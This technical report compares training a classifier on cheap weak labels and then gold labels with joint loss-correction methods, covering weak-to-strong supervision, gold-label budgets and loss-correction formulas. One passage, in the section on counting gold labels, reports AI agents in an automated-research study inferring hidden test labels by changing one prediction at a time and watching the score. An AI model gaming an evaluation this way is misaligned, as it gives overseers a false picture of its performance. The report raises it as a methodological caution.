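# Training on weak labels and then gold labels, compared with joint noise correction

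## The setting: many weak labels, few gold labels, and two ways to use them

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples, each pairing an input with the answer the model should give. Careful labels take time and money, so a developer usually has only a few of them and many more cheap ones, some of which are wrong. How best to train on both is an old problem. Language models have made it more common because one model can now cheaply label another's training data.

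A weak label is cheap but often wrong. It may come from a hand-written rule, a crowd worker or a small model. One typical rule in *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) marks a film review as positive if it contains words such as "beautiful" or "talented". A majority vote of the five rules for that task labels about 74% of test reviews correctly. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong. A gold label is one that the developer treats as correct, usually because an expert wrote it. The gold budget is the number of gold labels available for all purposes.

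In this report's running example, a company wants to train a large model to judge whether a chatbot's answers to customers are accurate. A small model has already judged 10,000 answers. These judgments are the weak labels, and 80% of them are right, but nobody knows which 2,000 are wrong. An expert has judged 100 other answers, so the gold budget is 100. The company can also run the small model on those 100 answers and compare its labels with the expert's.

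During pretraining, the large model learned to predict text from a huge collection without labels for the task. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task. Validation means measuring the model on labelled examples kept out of training, so that the developer can choose between settings or checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Early stopping uses validation to decide when to end training. That decision matters more than usual with weak labels, because a neural network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones. Song and colleagues cite experiments in which networks fitted an entire training set no matter what share of its labels was corrupt.

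### Random, class-conditional and systematic error

A model can learn very different things from two sets of weak labels that are both 80% right. Suppose half of the 10,000 answers are accurate.

When errors are random, every answer has the same probability of being mislabeled, so nothing about an answer predicts whether its label is wrong. The small model then mislabels about 1,000 of the accurate answers and about 1,000 of the inaccurate ones. This is called symmetric noise, which Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, define by a fixed probability of a flip, with every wrong class equally likely.

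In class-conditional noise, the probability of an error depends only on the true class. A lenient labeller might pass 1,800 of the 5,000 inaccurate answers (36%) and reject only 200 of the 5,000 accurate ones (4%). The total is still 2,000 errors, but most are now inaccurate answers that were passed. A table with a row for each true class and a column for each possible label describes the pattern. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which annotators mistake for a cat more often than for a fish.

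Systematic errors recur on recognisable kinds of input, so a model can learn them. Suppose the small model accepts every long, fluent answer, and all 2,000 of its mistakes are long, inaccurate answers. The table of error rates would show that 40% of inaccurate answers get the wrong label, but not that the rate is 100% for long ones and zero for short ones. A large model could fit these weak labels perfectly by learning to accept long answers. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists real-world examples, including a language model that consistently misclassifies certain topics or does worse on particular linguistic styles.

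The research literature often studies a broader category, instance-dependent noise, which covers any error whose probability varies with the input. Islam and colleagues consider it the realistic case, since labellers make more mistakes on hard or ambiguous examples. A model can learn and repeat the systematic part of this noise, but some of the noise is close to unlearnable. If a labeller guesses on blurred photographs, for example, the errors predictably fall on those photographs, but the wrong labels follow no pattern.

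In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) at Intel tested how much the pattern of label errors matters. They fine-tuned a classifier of about 395 million parameters on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled, with some of the labels deliberately corrupted. Replacing 20% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with the option that the classifier was already most likely to confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points, nearly as much as replacing 40% at random, which lowered it by 8.7. These are single runs on synthetic data, and Khan and Misri picked the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. Their confusable errors were also only class-conditional, and they did not test errors that depend on the input.

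### Sequential training, joint correction and two baselines

In sequential training, the company fine-tunes the large model on the 10,000 weak labels and then continues training it on the 100 gold ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, use a standard version in which the two sets do not overlap and each stage stops early based on its own validation set. Early stopping in the second stage requires setting aside some of the 100 gold labels for validation. Zhu and colleagues instead fix the second stage at 6,000 steps in advance and train on every gold label they have.

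Joint correction covers any method that uses gold labels to change how the model learns from the weak labels. Song and colleagues group its three main families together as "loss adjustment". The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels, and training reduces it.

Loss correction leaves the weak labels unchanged and builds an estimate of their error pattern into the loss. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) first train a model on the weak labels, then run it on the gold examples to estimate the table of error rates, which gives how often each true class receives each weak label. They then train a second model on the weak labels, using the table to convert its predictions of the true class into predictions of the weak label before computing the loss. If the table shows that the labeller often marks inaccurate answers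 as accurate, the second model receives only a small penalty for calling an answer inaccurate when the weak label calls it accurate.

Reweighting gives each weak example a weight based on how trustworthy it seems, so examples with low weights have little effect on the model. Filtering is reweighting with only two weights, 0 and 1. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network on gold labels to predict from the weak model's internal activations whether a weak label is correct. They keep only the examples with the highest scores, but note that the same scores could serve as weights.

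Relabelling replaces the weak labels. The company could fine-tune a model on its 100 gold labels, have that model judge the 10,000 answers again, and train on the new judgements. Milder versions blend the old label with the new prediction. The result depends on the fine-tuned model's accuracy. If it is right on only 75% of the answers, the new labels are worse than the weak labels, which were 80% right.

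The two approaches can overlap. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues also train their corrected model directly on the gold examples. A developer can also correct the weak labels first, then finish by training on the gold ones.

Any comparison between these methods needs two baselines. One is gold alone, which means fine-tuning on the 100 gold labels and ignoring the 10,000 weak ones. It shows whether the weak labels were worth using. As the number of gold labels grows, gold alone tends to catch up with methods that also use weak labels. The number at which it catches up is the crossover point.

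Mixing means training on weak and gold examples together, with no correction. Zhu and colleagues try it in two forms. Pooling the two sets would make gold examples 1% of the company's training data. Filling half of every batch (the group of examples used for a single update of the model) with gold examples would mean training on each gold example about a hundred times as often as each weak one. Without a mixing baseline, an improvement that came only from including gold examples may be credited to a joint method's correction. Hendrycks and colleagues ran both kinds of baseline, one with gold examples only and one with all the data uncorrected.

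### Weak-to-strong supervision and performance gap recovered

Much of the recent interest in weak labels comes from AI safety research. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, were concerned with a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves. They studied it by analogy, with a small model in the place of the human supervisor. The procedure has three steps. A small model, fine-tuned on correct labels, labels a fresh set of examples. A large model, the student, trains on those weak labels. A second copy of the large model trains on correct labels and marks the ceiling, the performance that perfect supervision would have produced. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, places the student between the other two:

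$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the company's small model scores 80% on a test set, the large model trained on the small model's labels scores 86%, and a large model trained on 10,000 gold labels would score 90%. Then PGR is (86 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.6, meaning the student has recovered 60% of the gap. EleutherAI note in a replication with open models that a student that reproduced every judgement of its supervisor, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

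Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. The kind of error mattered here too. In one set of tests that held the accuracy of the weak labels fixed, students quickly learned to copy mistakes that fell on the longest prompts, but they often kept improving throughout training when the mistakes were random.

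PGR needs careful interpretation when the methods being compared also use gold labels. Its ceiling is the performance of a model trained on plentiful gold labels, which the company does not have. That ceiling is much higher than the baseline trained on 100 gold labels alone. PGR is also unstable when the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is small. EleutherAI left four datasets out of their further results because all three models were nearly perfect on them.

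Similar measures can also give quite different results. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a measure called Recovery, which uses the large model before fine-tuning as its baseline instead of the weak model. In one of their tests, the weak teacher scored 43.1%, the student before fine-tuning 73.8%, the student trained on unfiltered weak labels 74.7%, and the student trained on correct labels 81.2%. These scores give a Recovery of 12% but a PGR of 83%, because PGR counts the student's initial lead over the teacher as a gain from the weak labels.

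### Counting gold labels

A fair comparison gives every method the same budget of gold labels. Every gold label a method uses counts towards that budget, whether it is used to train the model, estimate the noise, set the weights or pick a checkpoint. If one method fine-tunes on 100 gold labels while another estimates error rates from 100 and tunes its learning rate on 500 more, the second has a budget of 600, and the first should have 600 too. Gold labels in the final test set don't count, as long as nobody uses them to make a choice.

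The rule matters because the choice of checkpoint can affect results considerably. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to choose the best point to stop training, which raised PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end and by 10 points over stopping by weak labels. They call this cheating and don't consider it a valid method, since their setting assumes that no correct labels exist. EleutherAI used weak labels to decide when to stop training their students, which requires no gold labels. Mallen and Belrose count the training and validation labels of both stages towards the budget. Zhu and colleagues found that many correction methods had relied on clean validation data that nobody counted. They ask researchers to report how far each method depends on such data and how many gold labels a model trained on gold alone would need to match it.

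The trade-off is harder when there are few gold labels. If the company sets aside 50 of its 100 gold labels for validation, it halves its gold training data and gets only a rough estimate of accuracy. An accuracy of 85% measured on 50 examples has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is larger than the difference between many of the methods the company might want to compare.

Gold labels can also leak through evaluation scores. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues let AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for the best method that two human researchers had tuned. The agents never received the test labels, but they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the researchers wrote that "essentially our test set is a validation set". Some agents changed one prediction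 at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team disqualified such entries and tested the best method on new data, where PGR was 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. A trial at production scale produced no statistically significant gain.

Two cases are harder to judge. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train their filter on gold labels from a different dataset because, they argue, labels are plentiful for well-studied tasks and scarce for new ones. That is reasonable, but every method should then be allowed to use those labels, and none of the baselines in their main results on general-knowledge questions fine-tunes the student on them. Mallen and Belrose use gold labels to train the weak labeller itself, fine-tuning their small model on 8,000 correct labels. Their budget cannot include these labels, because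 it prices a gold label at one dollar and has a maximum of about 4,100 dollars. Leaving them out may be acceptable when the small model stands in for a fallible human, but a company that had bought 8,000 gold labels to build a labeller would have to count them, and should also try fine-tuning the large model on them directly.

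## The case for weak labels first and gold labels second

Sequential training relies on the idea that the data a model trains on last has the most influence on its predictions. The model first learns the task from the weak labels, along with the labeller's mistakes. A short stage of training on gold labels can then undo many of those mistakes without anyone having to find them, estimate how often they occur or change the loss. Zhu and colleagues made the strongest case for this order in *Weaker Than You Think*. They found that a developer with enough gold labels to make correction methods work can usually do as well by training on the uncorrected weak labels and then fine-tuning on the gold ones.

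### The procedure, step by step

Mallen and Belrose describe their version in enough detail to reproduce. They give a pretrained language model a new output layer, with random weights, that produces a score for the task. They then train with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights to the model and updates those instead of the original ones.

The model first trains on weak examples in batches of 32 for at most 625 steps. That is 20,000 examples, or about two passes through the company's 10,000 weak labels.

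Early stopping usually ends the stage sooner. Mallen and Belrose save a checkpoint every 50 steps or every pass through the data, whichever comes first, and measure its AUROC on validation examples. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. They stop training when four consecutive measurements fail to beat the best so far by at least 0.01, and carry the checkpoint with the highest AUROC into the next stage. These validation labels are also weak, so the stage uses no gold labels.

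The developer then resets the optimizer, the algorithm that turns the errors on each batch into changes to the model's weights. Adam, a common choice, keeps two running averages for every weight: *m*, the average of recent gradients (how much the loss changes as the weight changes), and *v*, the average of their squares. Leaving out a small correction for the first few steps, each update to a weight θ is

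$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With Adam's default settings, *v* reflects roughly the last thousand steps. A gold stage may last only a few dozen, so without a reset the weak labels would still be affecting the size of the updates when it ended. Mallen and Belrose estimate the averages afresh at the start of each stage, while the learning rate climbs from zero over 40 steps, or over one pass through the data if that is shorter.

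In the gold stage, the model trains from the chosen checkpoint on gold examples only. Mallen and Belrose stop training by the same rule, now using gold validation labels. If the company trained on 50 of its 100 gold labels and kept the other 50 for validation, one pass through the training data would take two steps. Mallen and Belrose warn that the procedure is poorly suited to fewer than a dozen examples split between training and validation. They also chose their learning rates using correct labels on two datasets. The company could use those rates, but tuning its own would require paying for the labels.

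Zhu and colleagues train on gold labels for a fixed 6,000 steps, so this stage needs no validation labels. With 32 examples in a batch, that would mean about 1,900 passes through the company's 100 gold labels. Training that long on weak labels would probably make the model memorise their errors. A model can still overfit a small gold set, but the set has no wrong labels to memorise.

### What Zhu and colleagues compared

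Zhu and colleagues used eight English datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for weak supervision whose datasets have both weak and correct labels. Their model was RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters that Facebook released in 2019. The model judges whether reviews are positive in IMDb and Yelp, and sorts news stories by type in AGNews and questions by type in TREC. In SemEval and ChemProt, it identifies how two things mentioned in a sentence are related. In CoNLL-03 and OntoNotes, it finds and classifies names. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

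They compared plain fine-tuning on the weak labels with four more elaborate methods. L2R reweights the weak examples and MLC relabels them, both using gold labels as a guide. BOND and COSINE are forms of self-training, in which the model first trains on the weak labels and then on its own predictions. Neither trains on gold labels, although both had depended on them for validation. Only L2R and MLC therefore count as joint correction. The results for BOND and COSINE are evidence about whether clever use of weak labels can make up for a lack of gold ones.

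Zhu and colleagues first removed the gold validation labels. Without them, no method did better than the weak labels themselves, so a developer could have skipped the training and applied the labelling rules directly to new examples.

Weak validation labels are a poor substitute for gold ones because choosing the checkpoint with the highest agreement favours models that have learned the rules' mistakes. On the film reviews, a model that judged every review correctly would agree with only about 74% of the weak validation labels, while a model that reproduced the rules exactly would agree with all of them.

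### Results with gold labels in training

If every method needs some gold labels for validation, a developer could also use those labels for training. Zhu and colleagues compared COSINE, which used gold labels for validation, with a model fine-tuned on the same number of gold labels alone. COSINE performed better with fewer than five gold examples per class, but by about ten per class, the gold-only model usually performed better. In a task with two classes, ten per class is 20 labels, which an expert might produce in an afternoon.

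This result casts doubt on weak supervision in general, but it doesn't settle which of the two approaches is better, since it compares a method that never trains on gold labels with one that never trains on weak ones. In the more relevant experiment, Zhu and colleagues used the gold labels for validation during the weak stage and then fine-tuned each model on those same labels, so the second stage required no additional gold labels. After fine-tuning, the model first trained on weak labels without any correction matched or beat those first trained with L2R or COSINE, so most of any advantage these more elaborate methods had gained in the weak stage disappeared.

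L2R gained little from its gold stage because it had already used the gold labels. At every step, it estimates how changing the weights of the weak examples would affect the loss on the gold ones. The gold examples therefore shape the model throughout training, and fine-tuning on them afterwards adds little. Plain training uses the gold labels only to choose a checkpoint, so the model can still learn most of the information in them during fine-tuning. The comparison is nonetheless fair to L2R, because both models had the same gold labels.

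With 50 gold examples per class, training on weak labels first added less than one point over training on gold alone on six of the eight datasets. The company's 100 gold labels, split evenly between accurate and inaccurate answers, would also give it 50 per class. If its task behaved like those six datasets, the small model's 10,000 judgements would help very little. This finding weakens the case for sequential training as much as the case for joint correction, but a benchmark published in 2025 gives reason to doubt how general it is.

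The sequence is also simpler and takes less computing than the methods it replaces. Plain training makes one forward and one backward pass through the model for each batch. L2R tries out an update, checks its effect on gold examples and then makes the real update, so the same number of steps takes several times as much computing. MLC trains a second network alongside the main one, and self-training adds a further phase after the initial fit to the weak labels. These methods also have more settings to tune. A method that needs more computing and tuning should have to show a clear gain in accuracy, and L2R and COSINE did not show one after the gold stage.

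### Why not train on both at once?

Zhu and colleagues found that training on weak labels and then gold labels did better in most cases than mixing the two in a single stage, which would be even simpler. This was true both when they pooled the labels and when they used half-gold batches.

A small calculation suggests why. Suppose a flexible model trains for long enough with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. For each kind of input that it can recognise, its predicted probability then approaches the average of the labels it received for that kind. Let *q* be the share of these inputs that the weak labels mark as accurate and *p* the share that really are accurate. If gold examples make up a fraction λ of the training on them, the prediction approaches

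$$f = (1-\lambda)\,q + \lambda\,p$$

For the long, inaccurate answers that the small model always accepts, *q* = 1 and *p* = 0. Pooling the company's data makes λ about 0.01, so the trained model gives these answers a 99% chance of being accurate. With half-gold batches, λ is 0.5 and the prediction is 50%. A gold stage sets λ to 1 and moves the prediction towards 0, the right answer.

Mixing does much less harm when the small model's errors are random. If the small model wrongly passes 20% of inaccurate answers of every kind, then *q* = 0.2. Half-gold batches bring the prediction to 10%, and pooling leaves it just under 20%, so the model correctly rejects the inaccurate answer either way.

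The calculation leaves out the risk that a long enough gold stage could damage what the model correctly learned from the weak labels. A hundred gold examples cannot cover every kind of input, so the sequence works only if the gold stage corrects the mistakes it has examples of and leaves most of the model's other behavior unchanged.

### Two experiments on why the gold stage works

Zhu and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the conditions behind the result. One varied how much text the model had seen in pretraining, and found that models with more pretraining better resisted the errors in the weak labels. This makes sense if pretraining has already given the model a good representation of the task. A model that can tell a favourable review from an unfavourable one needs the labels mainly to learn which distinction the developer wants. A model with little pretraining has to learn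 what a favourable review is from the weak labels, and the easiest thing to learn from them may be a rule that looks for the word "beautiful".

In the other experiment, Zhu and colleagues built gold sets whose labels agreed with the weak labels at different rates, then ran the gold stage on each set. Performance fell once more than 70% of the gold labels agreed with the weak ones. Most of the improvement from the gold stage therefore comes from examples whose gold labels contradict the weak ones.

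In the company's case, the small model gets every long, inaccurate answer wrong, so a gold set with complete agreement would contain none of them. Every long answer in the set would be accurate, and fine-tuning on it would give the large model more evidence for the mistaken rule that long answers are accurate.

The company can't directly choose how often the gold labels agree with the weak ones, because it doesn't know which weak labels are wrong until the expert has checked them. If 80% of the weak labels are right and the expert judges 100 answers picked at random, about 80 gold labels will agree with the weak ones. That rate of agreement is already above the 70% at which performance began to fall. The expert's labels would probably be more useful if the company sent answers that the small model is likely to have misjudged.

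One way to look for such answers is uncertainty sampling, which Mallen and Belrose include among their methods. After the weak stage, they buy gold labels for the examples to which the model assigns a probability closest to 50%. The expert therefore has to wait until the weak stage has finished. More seriously, the method may miss systematic errors. A large model that has learned to accept every long answer will be confident about the long, inaccurate ones, so uncertainty sampling would miss the examples that the company most needs to correct. Labelling a few answers of each recognisable type, such as long and short, would be safer.

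### Newer tests of the order

Several papers from 2026 find that the sequence beats mixing in settings quite different from the WRENCH datasets. *BARRAC* (2026) covers sentiment and related classification tasks in Arabic dialects, with synthetic training data and 100 gold labels. Fine-tuning the Arabic language model ARBERTv2 on the synthetic data and then on the gold labels gave an average score of 63.93, compared with 60.92 for the best variant that mixed the two throughout training. The sequence scored higher on every dataset, with the largest gain, 4.82 points, on the one named for its dialects. The paper's explanation, which matches the calculation above, is that errors in the noisy labels persist into the final model when those labels stay in the mix until the end.

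However, the comparison in *BARRAC* changes more than the order. Only the mixed variants used a form of self-training in which the model relabels the synthetic examples, so some of the three points may come from that difference. The paper also attributes about a third of the total improvement over direct fine-tuning to the training strategy, which implies a total of roughly nine points. That is far more than the weak stage added on most of the WRENCH datasets, and it suggests that weak labels can still help a lot when there are only 100 gold labels.

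*GEAR* (2026) studies distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher), on tabular data. The student trains first on generated rows labeled with the teacher's predictions, and then on real rows. On each task, the researchers checked whether the final student was at least as accurate as it had been after the generated rows alone. Two-stage training passed this check more often than mixed training in every comparison, by 4.2 to 48.7 percentage points, though mixing was sometimes competitive, depending on which program generated the rows. The evidence for training on gold labels second is somewhat indirect, because GEAR's second stage keeps some of the teacher's predictions alongside the real labels.

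*khammoon* (Sirichotedumrong, Na-Thalang and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative of the new tests because it tried correction and a gold stage both separately and together. The task is to divide Thai text, which is written without spaces, into its smallest meaningful units. A language model with 30 billion parameters labelled about 70 million characters. Its errors were systematic. It tended to leave common compounds whole when the guideline said to split them, and 20 strings accounted for 39% of the boundaries it missed between Thai characters. Human annotators labelled 1,484 sentences for use in correction and fine-tuning.

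A small network trained on the uncorrected weak labels scored 0.9772 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false boundaries and has a maximum of 1. Fine-tuning it on the human-labelled sentences raised the score to 0.9971. When half of each fine-tuning batch came from the weak labels, the score was 0.9928, about two and a half times as far from a perfect score. Sirichotedumrong and colleagues also used the human-labelled sentences to correct the weak labels before training. Correction alone gave 0.9955, less than fine-tuning alone. Doing both gave 0.9974, barely better than fine-tuning alone.

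These scores favour the sequence, but they don't reflect a fault that the researchers found in the model's output. The 1,484 gold sentences never mention COVID-19, and they always split words at hyphens. After fine-tuning on them alone, the model began to split "COVID-19" into three pieces. The validation sentences come from the same source as the gold ones, so they were unlikely to reveal many losses of this kind. To avoid the problem, the researchers mixed corrected weak labels into the gold stage when training the released model, which lowered F1 by only 0.0002. Mixing in uncorrected weak labels lowered it by 0.0043. Correction is therefore useful even when it hardly changes the score, because it makes the weak labels safe enough to keep in training, where they can help the model retain what the gold set doesn't cover.

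The company could have the same problem. If none of its 100 gold examples were about refunds, a long gold stage might make the large model worse at judging answers about refunds, and a validation set of 50 similar examples would probably not show the decline.

The Thai experiment is limited evidence about other tasks for two reasons. Its gold set has few sentences but about 71,000 marked boundaries, so it contains much more information than 100 yes-or-no judgements. Its network has only about a million parameters and was not pretrained. The experiment also has no gold-only baseline, so it is unclear how much the 70 million characters of weak labels contributed. However, the two-stage training took little compute. Each run had 6,000 steps on weak labels and 1,000 on the fine-tuning data, and took a few minutes on a single H100 graphics processor.

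Researchers in computer vision use the same order. *Label-Efficient School Detection from Aerial Imagery via Weakly Supervised Pretraining and Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains detectors on automatic labels and then on 50 to 100 hand-labelled images, and reports consistent gains across several types of detector. Every experiment also uses the same separate validation set, so the total number of gold-labelled images is higher than 50 to 100.

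### What the 2023 experiments left out

The newer papers strengthen the case for a gold stage over mixing, but only the Thai experiment also compares a gold stage with joint correction. The main evidence on that comparison still comes from the 2023 experiments, which have some important gaps.

RoBERTa is old and small, and developers now fine-tune models hundreds of times larger. The pretraining experiment suggests that stronger models would resist weak-label errors better, which should help plain training, but this is an extrapolation from models that are all weak by current standards. At least one finding doesn't seem to carry over to larger models. Without gold validation data, the RoBERTa models failed to beat their weak labels, whereas the large students in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments lost only part of their gains when weak labels were used to choose when to stop training.

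The weak labels also came from simple rules, many of them based on keywords. A model can easily learn the errors of such rules, because it can predict the weak label from the keyword. It may also unlearn them easily from a few gold examples, such as unfavourable reviews that contain the word "beautiful". A language model's labelling errors may follow subtler patterns, and 20 contradicting examples might not be enough to reveal them.

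None of the four methods was a form of loss correction, which is the most important omission for a comparison with joint correction. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, fills part of this gap. It tested loss correction and three other ways of handling label errors on BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa. Loss correction had the true table of error rates instead of an estimate, the best possible condition for it. On news and review datasets with artificially added errors, the best method beat plain BERT with early stopping by less than 4 points. On news topics in Hausa and Yorùbá, with weak labels from keyword lists, the margin was under 1.5 points.

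Plain BERT was a hard baseline to beat partly because early stopping worked well, even though the validation labels were weak. With artificial errors, a model can't improve its validation score by learning random flips, so the most accurate model also tends to agree best with the weak labels. BERT lost only about 10 points of accuracy when 70% of the news labels were wrong. Keyword errors were more harmful, with a loss of up to 35 points on the Hausa dataset, where about half of the training labels were wrong. Using the true table of error rates could not prevent this loss, since the table doesn't show which words cause the mistakes.

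The 2022 experiments had no gold stage, so they do not compare loss correction with sequential training, but they do suggest that a perfect table would have added little on rule-made labels like those in WRENCH. However, the Hausa and Yorùbá training sets are small, with 2,045 and 1,340 examples, and loss correction assumes that errors depend only on the true class, which fits keyword errors poorly. It is more likely to help where that assumption holds.

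## The case for correcting the loss

In a gold stage, each gold label teaches the model the right answer to one example. Supporters of loss correction would use the same labels to measure how often the weak labeller errs and in which direction. A hundred labels may be too few to teach a hard task, but they can be enough to estimate a handful of error rates. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this makes correction the more efficient use of gold labels, because a model fine-tuned on very few of them generalises poorly. With the error rates, the company could treat its 10,000 weak labels like the results of a medical test with known rates of false positives and false negatives, which carry a lot of information together even though no single result is reliable.

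### Forward correction

Researchers call the table of error rates the corruption matrix, C. Its entries are

$$C_{ij} = p(\text{weak label} = j \mid \text{true class} = i)$$

The lenient labeller described earlier passes 36% of inaccurate answers and rejects 4% of accurate ones. With accurate answers in the top row and the weak label "accurate" in the left column, its matrix is

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & 0.04 \\ 0.36 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

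Let $p_i(x)$ be the model's probability that input *x* belongs to true class *i*. If errors depend only on the true class, the probability that *x* receives weak label *j* is

$$\tilde{p}_j(x) = \sum_i C_{ij}\, p_i(x)$$

Forward correction compares this converted prediction with the weak label, so the loss is $-\log \tilde{p}_j(x)$ instead of $-\log p_j(x)$. After training, the developer drops the matrix and uses $p(x)$.

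Suppose the large model gives an answer a 10% chance of being accurate, but the weak label is "accurate". The ordinary loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. The converted prediction is 0.10 × 0.96 + 0.90 × 0.36 = 0.42, which lowers the loss to 0.87, because this labeller often passes bad answers. If the model instead gives an answer a 90% chance of being accurate and the weak label is "inaccurate", the converted prediction is 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.10, and the loss is still 2.30. The loss stays high because this labeller seldom rejects a good answer, which makes its rejections more informative than its approvals.

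The correction can change the model's final decisions. Suppose 30% of a group of similar answers are accurate. The lenient labeller passes 96% of accurate answers and 36% of inaccurate ones, so it passes 54% of the group (0.30 × 0.96 + 0.70 × 0.36). A model trained on the raw labels learns to predict 54%, which is above the 50% cutoff, so it accepts the group. With forward correction, the only prediction that converts to 54% is 30%, the true rate, so the model rejects the group. Without correction, the model would accept any answer with more than a 23% chance of being accurate.

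Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) proved in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that, with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and the true noise matrix, minimising the corrected loss on weak labels gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on gold labels. The matrix must be invertible, which rules out cases such as two classes that have the same probability of receiving each weak label.

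Correction helps less if the small model mislabels 20% of both classes, because an uncorrected model with enough data would make the same decisions as a corrected one. Correction can then help only by making better use of limited data. It matters most when the small model mislabels some classes more often than others, especially if it mislabels most of a class.

Patrini and colleagues also tested backward correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix. For the lenient labeller, the loss for a weak label of "inaccurate" is then 1.6 times the ordinary loss for "inaccurate" minus 0.6 times the loss for "accurate". The corrected loss is right on average but can be negative for a single example. Forward correction usually worked better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Patrini and colleagues gave 60% of the images in five classes the label of a similar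 class. A 32-layer network reached 53.6% accuracy without correction and, given the true matrix, 74.3% with backward correction and 87.6% with forward correction.

### Why spend gold labels on the matrix?

A developer can try to estimate the matrix without gold labels. Patrini and colleagues first train a network on the weak labels and find, for each class, the example to which the network assigns the highest probability of that label. They assume that this example really belongs to the class, and use the network's probabilities for it as that class's row of the matrix.

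The method worked well on film reviews with error rates of 5% and 40%, close to those of the lenient labeller. A recurrent network scored 71.4% without correction, 84.2% with the estimated matrix and 84.7% with the true one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the method failed. With 60% of labels moved to a similar class, accuracy was 17.1% without correction, 15.9% with the estimated matrix and 68.4% with the true one. These figures come from single runs, but the gap of more than 50 points between the estimated and true matrices is a strong reason to want a better estimate, which gold labels can provide.

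### Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their method, outlined earlier, Gold Loss Correction. Once they have trained a model on the weak labels, they run it on the gold examples. For each true class *i*, they average its outputs over the set $A_i$ of gold examples in that class, which gives row *i* of the estimated matrix:

$$\hat{C}_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|} \sum_{x \in A_i} \hat{p}(\text{weak label} = j \mid x)$$

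They then train a new model on both sets together, using the forward-corrected loss on weak examples and the ordinary loss on gold ones.

Averaging the model's probabilities is better than counting its most likely labels. If the model gives every inaccurate answer a 36% chance of the weak label "accurate", averaging gives the correct error rate of 36%, while counting gives zero because the most likely label is always "inaccurate". Hendrycks and colleagues tested counting as a baseline and found its estimates highly biased. The company could also run the small model on the gold examples and count its actual labels, which avoids this bias but gives a noisier estimate when the errors are random.

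The averaging step requires that, for a given input, the true class gives no further information about the weak label. A small model that has no access to the expert's answer meets this condition.

### Results by noise type and share of gold labels

Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted the labels of image and text datasets in three ways. Uniform noise replaces a label with one drawn at random from all classes. Flip noise moves labels from each class to one particular wrong class. Hierarchical noise moves them at random among similar classes, such as beds and couches. For each type, they trained networks at eleven levels of corruption, from none to complete, and reported the area under the error curve, which is roughly the test error averaged over those levels. The table gives some of the results, in percent. IMDB contains film reviews in two classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

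| Dataset | Noise | Gold share | Gold alone | All labels, uncorrected | Matrix estimated without gold | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform | 5% | 82.4 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform | 25% | 52.2 | 45.4 | 43.6 | 27.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flip | 5% | 82.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 27.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flip | 25% | 52.2 | 59.6 | 57.5 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hierarchical | 5% | 82.4 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 34.8 |
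| CIFAR-100 | Hierarchical | 25% | 52.2 | 54.3 | 47.0 | 25.4 |
| IMDB | Uniform | 5% | 36.9 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 25.0 |
| IMDB | Uniform | 25% | 22.2 | 21.4 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| IMDB | Flip | 5% | 36.9 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 25.2 |
| IMDB | Flip | 25% | 22.2 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 18.5 |
| SVHN | Uniform | 1% | 79.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 | 28.1 |
| SVHN | Flip | 1% | 79.7 | 51.0 | 43.9 | 21.7 |

The gains are largest for flip noise, as the theory predicts, but the averages overstate how much a typical developer would gain because they include noise strengths at which most labels are wrong. When every label in a two-class task is flipped, an uncorrected model learns everything backwards, while a model with the right matrix loses no accuracy. The company's weak labels are 80% right, so an uncorrected model would not fail this way. Under uniform noise, correction lowered the error by only 1.7 points on IMDB with 5% gold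 labels, and it did worse than no correction on SVHN with 1% gold labels, which is about the company's share.

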